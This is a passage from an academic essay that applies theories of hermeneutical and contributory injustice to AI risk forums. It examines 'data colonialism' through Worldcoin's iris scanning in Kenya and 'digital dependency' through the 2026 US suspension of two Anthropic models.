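Clanchy's definition concerns people who want to make something about themselves understood, as Blake wants the assessor to know about his heart. Of the three concepts, only the third, extractive annotation labour, fits this definition easily, because a labeller who uses it is usually describing her own working day. People who use the other two need not be describing themselves. Someone who says that data colonialism exists is making a claim about companies, states and several centuries of history, and someone who says that a country is digitally dependent is talking about contracts and data centres.

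Clanchy's 2023 thesis makes this difficulty worse. Clanchy argues that hermeneutical injustice wrongs people both as knowers and as the thing to be known, and suggests treating cases where people are wronged only as the thing to be known as content-focused injustice. An economist in Accra who writes an analysis of cloud contracts that nobody reads is in the opposite position. She is a knower but not the subject of her analysis, so it isn't obvious that either of Clanchy's definitions covers her.

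Catala offers one way around the problem, by applying contributory injustice to academic fields. Suppose the leading journals in a field keep rejecting work that uses a certain method. The rejected researchers lose the chance to shape how the field understands its subject, even though that subject may have nothing to do with their own lives. Catala counts this as "incidental" contributory injustice, because the bias affects people only within one profession and not in other settings, such as the clinic or the courtroom. If the charge against the forums were of this kind, it would be a real but fairly modest complaint by some experts about others.

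But Catala doesn't think the line between the two kinds is firm. One example is researchers who don't speak English as a first language and whose English-speaking colleagues take their work less seriously. Language and experience shape how people see a field's objects of study, so rejecting a researcher's account of those objects can amount to rejecting her account of an important part of social life, even if the loss seems to concern only the objects themselves. This is plausible for digital dependency. An official who has watched a foreign supplier change its terms, and found that her ministry had no alternative, has learned about a structure by living under it. The claim is less plausible for a general theory of capitalism that happens to use examples from Africa.

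Another way around the problem is to return to Dotson's wording, which mentions a contribution to shared resources and doesn't restrict it to facts about the speaker. Clanchy thinks this wording misleads, because in Dotson's surrounding discussion hearers fail to take up people's accounts of their own experience, although she interprets experience broadly enough to include what a writer was trying to achieve. Clanchy also argues that if Dotson had meant a different harm from Fricker's, she would have listed it as a third difference. This argument is weak, since Dotson called her two differences "salient", which doesn't rule out others. Dotson's wording is a better fit than Clanchy's for a committee that pools knowledge. Clanchy's version is still useful because it requires the refusal to harm somebody in particular, and refusing an idea that nobody relies on does nobody an injustice.

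Another problem is that Clanchy describes a single hearer, while a forum consists of many people. Other writers have already extended the idea to institutions. *That was just your life*, an article on dementia and advance medical directives, applies it to portrayals of dementia in public debate, medicine and popular culture. Patient organisations and activists have offered other accounts, which include lucid periods and personal growth, and academic research supports them, but the usual portrayal seems to reflect none of this. As in the case against the forums, the better-informed concepts are in print and have scholarly backing, but it is hard to say exactly who refused to use them.

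### The six conditions

The charge that a frontier-risk forum wrongs people by ignoring a concept of harm can be stated as six conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Origin: marginally situated people developed the concept, or reshaped it, to make sense of their own situation.
2. Fit: the concept picks out a harm that the forum's existing concepts miss or misdescribe.
3. Availability: the people who run the forum or write for it could have learned the concept with reasonable effort.
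4. Non-uptake: they don't reason with it, or let it affect what they count, measure or conclude.
5. Lack of good reason: neither the forum's remit, nor the evidence, nor an adequate substitute justifies leaving it out.
6. Thwarted contribution: people who use the concept therefore can't add what they know to the shared understanding of AI risk.

The first five conditions together amount to willful hermeneutical ignorance, in line with Pohlhaus's argument about dismissing concepts without learning them, and the sixth adds contributory injustice. The first can occur without the second. For example, an assessor could refuse to learn a concept that everyone else in the field had already picked up from other sources. She would be willfully ignorant, but the people who developed the concept would have lost very little. *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*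 does not make this distinction and treats Pohlhaus's and Dotson's terms as names for the same failure.

In Clanchy's account, a concept's fit depends on what the actual hearer tends to infer from it. By that test, "data colonialism" fits badly for an assessor who infers only that the speaker dislikes American companies. If this counted against the concept, any hearer could defeat the charge by being stubborn enough. So fit here has to depend on what a hearer would infer after learning to use the concept properly. Clanchy also treats a concept that the hearer has refused to learn as unavailable to the speaker, but here it counts as available because the hearer could have learned it.

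The fifth condition is the hardest to establish, because critics have to show the absence of any good reason for not learning the concept. In practice they can only test, one at a time, the reasons that a forum has given or could reasonably give. Even then, someone who was merely careless might meet all of the first five conditions, whereas Clanchy speaks of a "deliberate refusal". Treating those five conditions as enough for willful ignorance assumes that people who could have learned a concept, and had no good reason not to, have in effect refused it.

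Donnelly, who accuses white academic feminists of willful ignorance towards women of colour, concedes that proving everyone's intent would be nearly impossible. But in one of her cases, published writing supplies much of the evidence. Betty Friedan's *The Feminine Mystique* treated the frustrations of educated white housewives as those of American women in general, as the writer bell hooks complained. Yet Friedan had earlier written for a trade union newspaper about the "even more shocking" situation of African American women, who faced barriers of both sex and race. Comparing the two texts shows that Friedan knew about these women's situation when she wrote the book, but not why she left them out. A critic could make the same comparison between a forum's report and what its authors have published elsewhere.

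None of the six conditions concerns who sits on the forum. Clanchy points out that willful hermeneutical ignorance is possible, at least in principle, even when a group takes full part in journalism, politics, academia and law, the professions that do most to spread concepts. Its members can publish widely, and some people may still refuse to learn from them. Catala, by contrast, traces contributory injustice to a group's persistent exclusion from making mainstream concepts. The two views are compatible if exclusion is the usual cause but not a necessary one.

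Clanchy's example is non-binary people in England who seek treatment at gender clinics, where some doctors have a concept of being trans that excludes them. Clanchy thinks that, not long ago, the group's marginal position could explain the doctors' failure to understand. But non-binary people are now much more prominent, and doctors in this field ought to be educating themselves, so Clanchy considers willful ignorance the more likely explanation. This inference is a little quick, because the group's prominence shows only that the doctors could have learned. Some of them may have considered the broader concept and rejected it on clinical grounds, good or bad. Similarly, appointing more members from the Global South to a forum would make the missing concepts easier to learn, and so make failing to learn them harder to excuse.

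## Data colonialism

Two of the six conditions, origin and fit, depend on the concept itself, not on any forum's behavior. Data colonialism is a hard case for origin because the scholars best known for it teach in Britain and the United States. It is a hard case for fit because it rests on a comparison with conquest that other scholars, some of them Latin American, dispute.

### The thesis

The data colonialism thesis comes from Nick Couldry, a media sociologist at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, a communication scholar at the State University of New York at Oswego. They published it as an article, *Data colonialism* (2018), and then as a book, *The Costs of Connection* (2019). A review on an LSE blog quotes the book's definition of data colonialism as "the appropriation of human life" so that companies can continuously take data from it. The Berkman Klein Center (2024)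 quoted a very similar definition from them, "an emerging social order, specifically for the appropriation of human life", in the year their second book, *Data Grab*, came out.

Data colonialism is the appropriation of human life through data. A company first has to get people to act in ways that a machine can record, such as paying a bus fare by phone or looking into a camera. It then treats the record as raw material that was already there to be taken. The legal scholar Julie Cohen compares this to *terra nullius*, the doctrine under which European states claimed inhabited land as if nobody owned it.

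Couldry and Mejias mean "colonialism" literally. In 2016, the geographer Jim Thatcher and his colleagues used "data colonialism" as a metaphor for one more way in which capitalism grows by dispossessing people. Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, object that this reverses the history. Industrial capitalism grew out of the land, resources and labour that European powers had seized, and cotton planters were the first to achieve near-total control over a workforce. Couldry and Mejias think that taking data is a seizure on a similar scale, which opens a new stage of colonialism and will make new forms of capitalism possible.

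Part of the data colonialism thesis is a prediction that a new historical stage is beginning, which nobody can confirm until more of it has happened. The thesis also includes a more modest claim, which anyone can check now, that companies take something valuable from people, assuming it is theirs to take. The charge against the frontier-risk forums depends only on this second claim.

### Similar terms for different harms

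Several other writers link colonialism to digital technology, but they differ on where the harm lies. Michael Kwet uses "digital colonialism" to describe how American technology companies operate in the Global South, especially southern Africa. He argues that controlling the digital ecosystem gives them power over a country's politics, economy and culture, much as earlier economic empires had. Couldry and Mejias object that Kwet says little about Chinese companies, and that his account could be redescribed as ordinary surveillance capitalism in a former colony.

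Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist from Ethiopia, wrote about the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa in 2020. She argues that governments drove the older colonialism, but companies drive this one by selling African countries software that reflects Western values and suits African problems badly. She says this also keeps local products from developing. In her account, the damage comes mostly from imported software, while Couldry and Mejias attribute it to the extraction of data.

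Shakir Mohamed of Google DeepMind, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac use the term "algorithmic coloniality" for the way algorithms reproduce colonial power structures. They want to reform AI's standards of fairness, accountability and transparency, a much smaller project than ending a social order. An assessor who tested models for bias against African users would partly address algorithmic coloniality without considering data colonialism.

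Couldry and Mejias's thesis is also the least tied to place. They argue that data colonialism can happen wherever people live, although its effects are worse in former colonies, and that it has two centres, China and the West. This makes the thesis more general, but critics who want to describe a relation between rich and poor countries have to draw on other work for that.

### What follows from calling it colonial

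A new concept of harm is worth learning if it supports conclusions that people's existing concepts don't. The obvious existing concepts are privacy breach, bias and unequal access, and each has its own remedy.

If the problem is a breach of privacy, the remedy is proper consent, better security or deletion. If the problem is bias, the remedy is often more data. For example, if an iris scanner failed more often on Kenyan eyes, its engineers would want to photograph more Kenyan eyes. If the problem is unequal access, the remedy is to bring the service to more people. Facebook presented Free Basics, its scheme for free internet access in Africa, in this way. *TWAILing AI Governance* (Mudeyi and Effoduh, 2025) calls Free Basics a data-harvesting operation that gave users little in return and made the continent more dependent on Western platforms.

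The usual remedies for bias and unequal access can make data colonialism worse. This is good evidence that the concept fits the harm, because an assessor with only the other three concepts might record those remedies as progress.

Critics draw three further conclusions from the concept. First, people have had something taken from them without a fair exchange. Second, the taking is part of a continuing relation between places, so the next product will probably repeat it. Third, somebody owes redress, which might mean a share of the profits as well as an apology or a deleted file. Miracle Mudeyi and Jake Effoduh, who study how international law sustains global hierarchies, describe the continuing relation most concretely. They say investment treaties protect foreign companies and discourage African governments from passing data laws that would reduce those companies' profits.

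Only the first of these conclusions follows directly from the definition. The second needs an extra premise about treaties, infrastructure or history, because the same companies also take data from people in Ohio. The third needs an account of who owes what to whom. Couldry and Mejias call for "profound societal change", which is not a remedy a claimant can receive.

### Iris scans in Kenya

Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency and identity project that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. Its operators photograph people's irises with a device called the Orb, and each person receives a digital identity that is supposed to prove they are human. MIT Technology Review reporters, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin's First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects*, found its representatives in about two dozen countries, most of them developing ones, offering cash, tokens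 or AirPods but little information about the project's purpose. BuzzFeed News reported that, at that early stage, the company had stored almost half a million iris scans to train its algorithms. By the end of July 2023, more than 2.1 million people had registered (Fortune, 2023).

Kenya's data protection regulator learned in March 2022 that Tools for Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin, was collecting sensitive data from residents and sending it abroad. In June the regulator told the company to restrict processing for 60 days or until the company could show a clear lawful basis. The company replied in July that it had stopped signing people up with the Orb, but in September its lawyers wrote that processing would go ahead. The authorities suspended the project in August 2023, and the regulator cancelled the company's registration that September.

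Five Kenyan legal and human rights organisations, led by the Katiba Institute, had meanwhile gone to court. In the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled that Worldcoin had violated the constitutional right to privacy. Her reasons were specific:

- The companies had not carried out an adequate assessment of the risks to people's data.
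- They had started collecting before they had valid registrations.
- Consent was neither free nor informed, because people received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings (roughly 50 dollars) for a scan, and some recruiters accepted the terms on users' behalf.
- Nobody had shown that the data would have adequate protection abroad.

She prohibited further collection on these terms and gave the companies seven days to erase the scans under the regulator's supervision. In January 2026, the regulator announced that they had done so (Kagonye, 2026, *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*). Katiba Institute's *Institute welcomes deletion of unlawful data by Worldcoin* dates the confirmation to 20 January, more than eight months after the judgment.

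In data-protection terms, this was close to a complete victory. According to the regulator's evidence, a single consent form had covered several uses, including training AI models on iris images. The court ordered the companies to erase the biometric data, but it made no order about any model they had trained on it. Deleting an image doesn't remove its effect on a model that has already been trained on it, so the companies could keep the benefit of that training.

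The applicants had also asked the court to order the government to issue the guidelines on commercial use of personal data that the Data Protection Act requires. This request came closest to the question of who profits, but the judge declined it because the regulator had shown that it was already working on legislation. The applicants had sought orders to stop and undo the collection rather than damages, and she awarded no money to the people whose eyes Worldcoin had scanned. Compensation through the regulator is also uncertain, because a Kenyan judge said in an unrelated case about a camera in a clinic that the Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages, according to *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026).

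Someone who described the same events as data colonialism would start with ownership. Companies from the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands took patterns from the bodies of Kenyans, many of them poor, to build a product the companies would own. The consent form provided for sending the scans to Germany, the United States, India, Japan and Britain. Nora Mbagathi, director of the Katiba Institute, described the attitude behind this when she welcomed the deletion: "Globally, but especially in Africa, we are considered an extractable data source".

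This description adds a complaint about colonialism that would remain even if Worldcoin had obeyed the law. If the company had registered in time, assessed the risks, asked for separate consent to each use, offered no tokens and protected the scans abroad, there would be no data-protection complaint, but Kenyans would still be supplying the material and foreign owners would still be keeping the product. The main disagreement is over whether that would be a harm at all. A defender of the company would say that informed adults may give away a photograph of their eyes if they like. A critic would then have to argue that the terms are unfair even when the procedure is correct, for example because no individual Kenyan can know what her scan is worth to the company or bargain over the price.

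The colonial description is also wrong, or at least too simple, in treating this as appropriation without exchange, because Worldcoin did pay. Payment doesn't rule out the comparison, since colonial companies often paid too. In 1888 King Lobengula of the Ndebele, in what is now Zimbabwe, signed over mineral rights to agents of Cecil Rhodes in return for rifles and a monthly allowance, and later repudiated the deal, saying they had misled him about it. But critics who accept that there was an exchange have to show that it was unfair, which takes more evidence than showing that there was none.

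Some of the people who profited were Kenyan. Sources told Quartz that fraudsters signed up other Kenyans, sent tokens worth about 60 dollars to their own accounts and handed over the equivalent of seven dollars in cash. A local firm, Platinum De Plus, recruited for the project, and the regulator told the court that Orb operators earned a payment for each person they enrolled. A story about foreign companies and Kenyan victims has no obvious place for these people. It also doesn't list the duties that Worldcoin broke, and without such a list the judge would have had nothing to enforce. The regulator said that Kenya's legal standard of consent mirrors the European Union's and cited European judgments in support, so much of the protection Kenyans had from a Western company came from rules with a European model.

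The Katiba Institute argued in court about consent and impact assessments, and talked about extraction when explaining to the public why the case mattered. The two vocabularies seem to serve different purposes, and neither replaces the other.

### Objections to the comparison

One objection to the term "data colonialism" is that data, unlike land, can be copied without loss, so if colonialism means dispossession, it is hard to say what has been taken from people. Mining copper leaves less of it in the ground, but a woman whose iris the Orb has photographed still has her iris, and anyone else can photograph it too.

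She has lost some control over how others may identify her, and she can't change her iris as she would a password. The sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos (2024) suggests a further answer in *AI and the Epistemologies of the South*. He borrows the economic historian Karl Polanyi's idea of a fictitious commodity, which markets treat as a product although nobody made it for sale. Polanyi's examples were land, labour and money, and Santos adds personal data. On this view, part of the harm in colonising land was that outsiders could then own and trade it, and they can also own and trade a copy of someone's data.

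These replies are reasonable, but the objection still has some force. It means that critics have to judge the harm by who controls the copies and who gains from them, rather than by how much data leaves a country, as they might with copper. Because data is easy to copy, a company could also leave Kenyan researchers a copy of whatever it took with consent, a remedy that was never possible with land. The copy would help them only if they had the computers to use it, so digital dependency could limit this remedy.

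María Soledad Segura, who works in Argentina, and Silvio Waisbord object that colonialism was brutally violent and data collection is not. They think "data extractivism" describes the exploitation correctly without comparing it to colonialism. Couldry and Mejias agree that physical violence plays a smaller part today, but reply that colonisers always used many methods, including law and supposedly scientific record-keeping. They argue that a practice is colonial because of the worldview behind it, in which a few people claim a universal right to the world's resources.

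The reply is consistent, but for the people who lived under colonial rule, killing and forced labour were hardly one method among several. Kate Crawford, who writes about the physical resources AI uses, has worried that talk of data colonialism may hide aspects of historical colonialism. A definition based on an attitude to resources is also very broad, and could cover any monopolist with a strong enough sense of its own importance. The term "data extractivism" would keep the idea that companies take more than they give, and would support most of the same practical conclusions. It would lose the link to earlier takings from the same countries, which matters mainly to people who want redress for all the takings, past and present.

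Other critics say the thesis overlooks local differences. Stefania Milan and Emiliano Treré coined "data universalism" for treating data as if it existed outside history and worked the same way everywhere. They endorse the idea of data colonialism, but other scholars have used their warning to criticise it. Stefano Calzati argues that such a general theory is itself colonising. Segura and Waisbord add that Latin America's weaker infrastructure prevents data collection from spreading there as it did in Europe and North America.

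Couldry and Mejias answer that Big Data's promoters make the same claims in every country, so their opponents need a general account of those claims. Such an account doesn't assume that events turn out the same everywhere. On infrastructure, they point out that American companies are building the missing connections and have offered to help redesign Latin American welfare systems with machine learning. This is a fair defence of general theory, but researchers still have to find out what happened in particular countries, and Couldry and Mejias admit that research on China's role in Africa had yet to be done.

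The objection about agency is harder to answer. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist of digital labour, warned in 2017 that loose talk of colonialism places formerly colonised countries "outside change and agency", as if they never acted for themselves. The Kenyan case supports him. Kenyan organisations sued, the country's regulator investigated, and a Kenyan judge ruled against a foreign company, which deleted the scans.

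Colonised people also resisted, and sometimes won in court, so agency doesn't disprove colonialism. Mirca Madianou, who coined "technocolonialism" for similar practices in humanitarian aid, includes people's resistance in her account. Mudeyi and Effoduh mention Nigeria's rule that certain data must stay in the country, and the growing technology hubs in Lagos, Nairobi and Johannesburg. But they say these hubs still operate under outside standards, which "reinforce a continuity of imperial logics". Neither a weak local industry nor a thriving one is evidence of empire if both count as signs of it.

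A critic of the forums would therefore do better to rely on a narrow version of the concept, in which companies take data from people with little bargaining power, keep the gains abroad and leave the country with few means to change the terms. This version meets the condition of fit because it identifies a harm that can continue even when companies fully comply with privacy law, and that remedies for bias and unequal access can make worse. The claim that all data collection for profit is a new stage of colonialism is much less secure, and an assessor could consider it fairly and still reject it.

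### Whose concept it is

The condition of origin covers concepts that marginally situated people developed or reshaped. The phrase "data colonialism" began with Thatcher and his colleagues, who were writing from North America, rather than with marginally situated people. Couldry and Mejias trace even the earlier link between computing and colonialism to papers at international computing conferences in 2010 and 2012.

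The concept of data colonialism builds on the work of the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. In 1989 he published an essay in Spanish on "coloniality", his name for the hierarchies of wealth, race and knowledge that outlived colonial government. Couldry and Mejias take from him the point that Europeans presented their own way of seeing the world as universal reason, and they find the same presumption in the rhetoric of Big Data. Paola Ricaurte, who works in Mexico, applied coloniality to data at about the same time. She takes a feminist approach and gives more attention to how colonial rule and data systems have both overridden the knowledge of women and indigenous peoples.

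African writers have both used and changed the idea of data colonialism. Sabelo Mhlambi argues that AI governance should draw on Ubuntu, an African understanding of persons as constituted by their relations with others. Artwell Nhemachena and colleagues call for African sovereignty over data. Santos lists work on digital extraction in Africa, including an article by Ikem about China, which suggests that criticism in this literature is not limited to the West.

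So the concept meets the condition mainly through reshaping. But scholars can develop a concept on behalf of people who have never heard of it and might not want it. A professor in Mexico City or a lawyer in Nairobi is far better placed to develop a concept than someone who let a stranger scan her eyes for 50 dollars' worth of tokens. Mbagathi's remark helps because it shows that an organisation that brought a case about those scans was using the idea, even though she didn't use the academic term. However, she was speaking as a director, not as someone who had queued to be scanned.

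The involvement of Northern universities weakens the charge of willful hermeneutical ignorance in one respect. Pohlhaus's argument about who can best tell where common concepts fail gives assessors a reason to listen to the Katiba Institute about iris scans, but no special reason to study a theory of five centuries of capitalism. Whether they study that theory should depend on its merits, as with any other work.

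Publication in English also makes ignorance of the concept harder to excuse. A risk assessor in London might never have come across a 1989 essay in Spanish, but *The Costs of Connection* was published by Stanford University Press, and one of its authors teaches nearby. Couldry and Mejias warn against treating the idea as a "discovery" of the Global North, which would repeat the colonial ranking of knowledge that they criticise. A forum could make this mistake by citing only Couldry and Mejias. It would then have learned the concept, but Ricaurte, Nhemachena and the Kenyan litigants would have contributed no more to its understanding of AI risk than before.

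## Digital dependency

Dependency is an older idea than data colonialism, and its Southern origin is easier to show. Latin American economists and sociologists developed it in the 1950s and 1960s to explain why trade with richer countries wasn't making their own countries rich. The trade theory they had learned came from those richer countries, and they had seen it fail at home. They were not among the poorest people in their societies. One of the economists had run Argentina's central bank, and one of the sociologists later became president of Brazil. In the 1970s, governments across Africa, Asia and Latin America applied the idea of dependency to news.

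### From raw materials to news

Raúl Prebisch, a former central banker, set out the starting point of dependency theory in 1949, in his work for the United Nations' Economic Commission for Latin America. He divided the world into a "centre" that exported manufactured goods and a "periphery" that exported raw materials. He then looked at the terms of trade, meaning how much a country can import for a given quantity of exports. According to British price records, the same quantity of raw materials bought about a third fewer manufactured goods in the late 1930s than in the late 1870s.

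Prebisch explained the falling relative price of the periphery's exports by who kept the gains from higher productivity. In the centre, factory owners and unionised workers took most of the gains as profits and wages. In the periphery, competition and a surplus of workers pushed down the prices of what mines and plantations produced, so the gains went to foreign buyers. A country could therefore become more efficient every year and still fall further behind. Some of the decline in Prebisch's figures reflects cheaper shipping, because British import prices included freight. Economists still disagree about how large and steady the decline was.

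Prebisch's remedy was to industrialise. Brazil and Argentina did so, and Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto asked why they remained dependent. In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), they argued that local businesses and officials who profit from foreign ties also sustain dependency. Foreign companies might build the factories, but the technology and the investment decisions still came from abroad. Cardoso called the result "associated-dependent development", in which an economy grows while remaining dependent.

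In the 1970s, four Western agencies (Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied most of the foreign news in newspapers in the Global South, so an editor in Lagos might learn about events in Ghana from a dispatch edited in London. Juan Somavía, a Chilean lawyer who ran a research institute in Mexico City, was among those who saw this reliance as part of the same structure as economic dependency. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states outside the two Cold War blocs, demanded a New World Information and Communication Order.

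### What became of the MacBride report

UNESCO responded in 1977 by setting up a commission under Seán MacBride, a former Irish foreign minister and Nobel peace laureate. Its sixteen members included Somavía and the novelist Gabriel García Márquez. In their report, *Many Voices, One World* (1980), they accepted much of the Southern argument. They wrote that a few rich countries and transnational companies had come close to monopolising communications technology, and recommended reforming patent law to address this. They also condemned censorship.

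UNESCO's member states endorsed the idea of a new order later that year. Many Western news organisations campaigned against it because they feared that governments would license reporters and control what they wrote. They had reason to fear this, since the Soviet Union and several one-party states that supported the new order censored their own newspapers. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, complaining of bad management and hostility to a free press and free markets, and UNESCO lost a quarter of its budget. Britain left a year later. By the end of the decade, UNESCO had a new director-general and a communication strategy based on the free flow of information, and it had stopped pursuing the new order.

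This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants an international forum to adopt a Southern concept. Southern governments had most of the votes at UNESCO, and a commission had put their argument into an official report, but neither helped much after the largest contributor withdrew.

The episode is a less clear example of willful ignorance. Many opponents understood the demand and had a serious objection to one remedy, state involvement in the press. They said much less about how to reduce the dominance of four news agencies, which was a problem whether or not Moscow censored *Pravda*. Similarly, the men in Donnelly's office example turned a complaint about harassment into a discussion of a colleague's career. UNESCO kept a useful programme that paid for equipment and training, but it treated the problem as a shortage of both.

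### Four parts of the concept

Writers on AI now use "dependency" freely. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a "systemic technological dependency" in which countries have to adopt AI designed for very different societies. Mudeyi and Effoduh warn of a "cycle of technological dependency", and add that the World Trade Organization's intellectual property rules make it harder for Southern countries to develop alternatives. Used this broadly, the word can cover anything from slow internet to cultural influence. Digital dependency in the stricter sense has four parts.

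In digital dependency, hospitals, ministries or companies rely on a foreign system for work they would struggle to do without it. Others set the price and conditions and can withdraw the service. Leaving is also hard, because it involves moving data, rewriting software, retraining staff and perhaps accepting a worse product.

The fourth is losing the capacity to judge the system, or never acquiring it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes most member states as dependent on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and the panel notes that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use a local language and mobile money. A government without its own testers has to trust tests that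 a company in California may have designed for other languages and types of fraud.

This fourth part helps the others persist, because officials who cannot evaluate their present system cannot easily tell whether a cheaper or local one would be adequate. But not every bad experience with AI is an example of it. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) connects fears of Africa's "technological subjugation" with a scandal in which South African officials used a hallucinating AI system to draft policy. Somebody in the department could have checked the draft, so the scandal is better evidence of carelessness than of dependency.

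### Where the computing power is

The United Nations panel's figures for 2025 show how few countries have the means to build advanced AI:

| | Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | Notable AI models produced |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 59 |
| China | 15% | 35 |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 13 |

The last row includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so the Global South's share of computing power must be well below 10 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models. Parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated. ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and Nvidia in the United States each have at least 80 per cent of the world market for their step in making advanced chips. The three largest cloud providers together have over 60 per cent of the world cloud market.

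These figures measure where machines are, which is an imperfect guide to who controls them. An American company can own a data centre in Nairobi or Paris. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, argues that hosting computers on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington but wouldn't stop an American company from switching off its services in France. Concentration also doesn't amount to dependency by itself. A programmer in Johannesburg can rent computing power in Virginia, and as long as nobody interferes, she may not care where it is.

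### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing the model's safeguards, and thought it too minor to justify a recall. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

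According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

*America Switched Off My AI* (2026) is by a paying customer in South Africa who found out about the withdrawal when a test returned the message "Model isn't available." In Senegal, Mohamet's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026) called the withdrawal a signal that Africa could no longer ignore. India was Anthropic's second-largest market, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Tata Consultancy Services had announced the day before that it would train 50,000 employees to use Claude. The investor Mohandas Pai called for a national AI fund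 of about 5 billion dollars a year, and Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, urged Indians to use smaller, open models, including Chinese ones.

The Tata agreement looks a lot like the dependency Cardoso and Faletto described. It would bring skills and business to a large Indian company, which would then have good reason to defend the foreign connection. South Africa's deputy minister Mondli Gungubele was in a similar position when, in one speech, he complained about data leaving Africa and welcomed investment by foreign cloud providers.

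The immediate damage was probably modest, because nobody can have built much on a model that had been available for three days, and customers could go back to an older one. The episode is therefore much better evidence of control by others than of how hard it is to leave. Customers abroad could not contest the order, while Americans who had lost access could at least turn to their own representatives or courts. DW reported that a small group of American cybersecurity firms got Mythos 5 back first. After 1 July, Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* listed selected American organisations as having access, while international partners still had to wait for Anthropic to coordinate with the US government.

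The US government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described it as an unprecedented use of export law because it controlled the mere use of a model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks with Anthropic ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). In AI safety, the word usually means getting a system to do what people intend, but Lutnick used it in a way that left out the interests of most of the model's users.

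The rules for future models are also hard to see from abroad. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reported in August that the government had finished a "voluntary" framework for the most capable models but declined to make it public. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. A safety institute in Nairobi or Brasília that wanted to test a model before release would need to know whether the framework allowed the company to share it.

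The June order also bears on the condition of fit. Washington acted because a capable model could be misused for cyberattacks, a risk that frontier-risk forums take very seriously. An assessor who counted only misuse could record the withdrawal as a safeguard that worked. One who also had the concept of dependency would record a harm as well, because millions of people had just learned that a foreign government could end their access without notice or explanation. She might still support the order, since a dangerous model could hurt South Africans too, but she would have a reason to ask for notice, published criteria and a way for foreign users to appeal.

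### Is everyone dependent?

Rich countries also lost access to the models in June. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly been cut off. The European Union gets more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside. The United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make its chips. If every country depends on others, "dependency" may just be a negative term for trade.

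The Brazilian economist Theotonio dos Santos answered an older version of this objection in 1970. He argued that interdependence between countries becomes dependence when some can expand under their own power and others can expand only as a reflection of that expansion. A rough test for AI is what each side could do if the other cut it off. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines that nobody else can supply, while Senegal has nothing comparable to withhold from an American AI company. A country can also have power in one market and none in another. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, mines most of the world's cobalt and restricted exports in 2025 to raise the price.

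By this test, dependency is a matter of degree, and Britain and France are fairly dependent. That makes the concept more useful for a global assessment, but less useful to critics who want a line between North and South. It also fits Pohlhaus's account of how social position affects what people notice. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan: "This is something that we have always known, but never really felt." Nolan described the order as the first American use of a "kill switch" on AI. But the French AI and Digital Council pointed to an earlier case with ordinary software. In October 2019, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela because of an American executive order, so Venezuelans felt the effects of this dependency almost seven years before Europeans did. Adobe soon obtained a US licence to resume its services there.

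### Models that nobody can switch off

Some developers publish their models' "weights", the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, recommends that Africa use open-weight models that run on a worker's own handset and that no directive from Washington can turn off. If good open-weight models are free, leaving a foreign provider becomes much easier, and dependency on models may fall as a result.

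The best practical objection to the concept of digital dependency is that countries can use open-weight models, and it is partly right. The United Nations panel agrees that a producer cannot revoke access to such a model and that sensitive data can stay in the country. Researchers can also adapt the model to a local language, which helps them evaluate it.

But the panel rates users' control over such models as only "medium", because nobody can reproduce the model from its weights alone. Users still need chips and electricity, and somebody else decides whether to publish the next version. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that governments can still use export controls at the right chokepoints. So a clinic in Dakar that runs a downloaded model escapes the kill switch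 for that model, but may still need a foreign supplier for its replacement.

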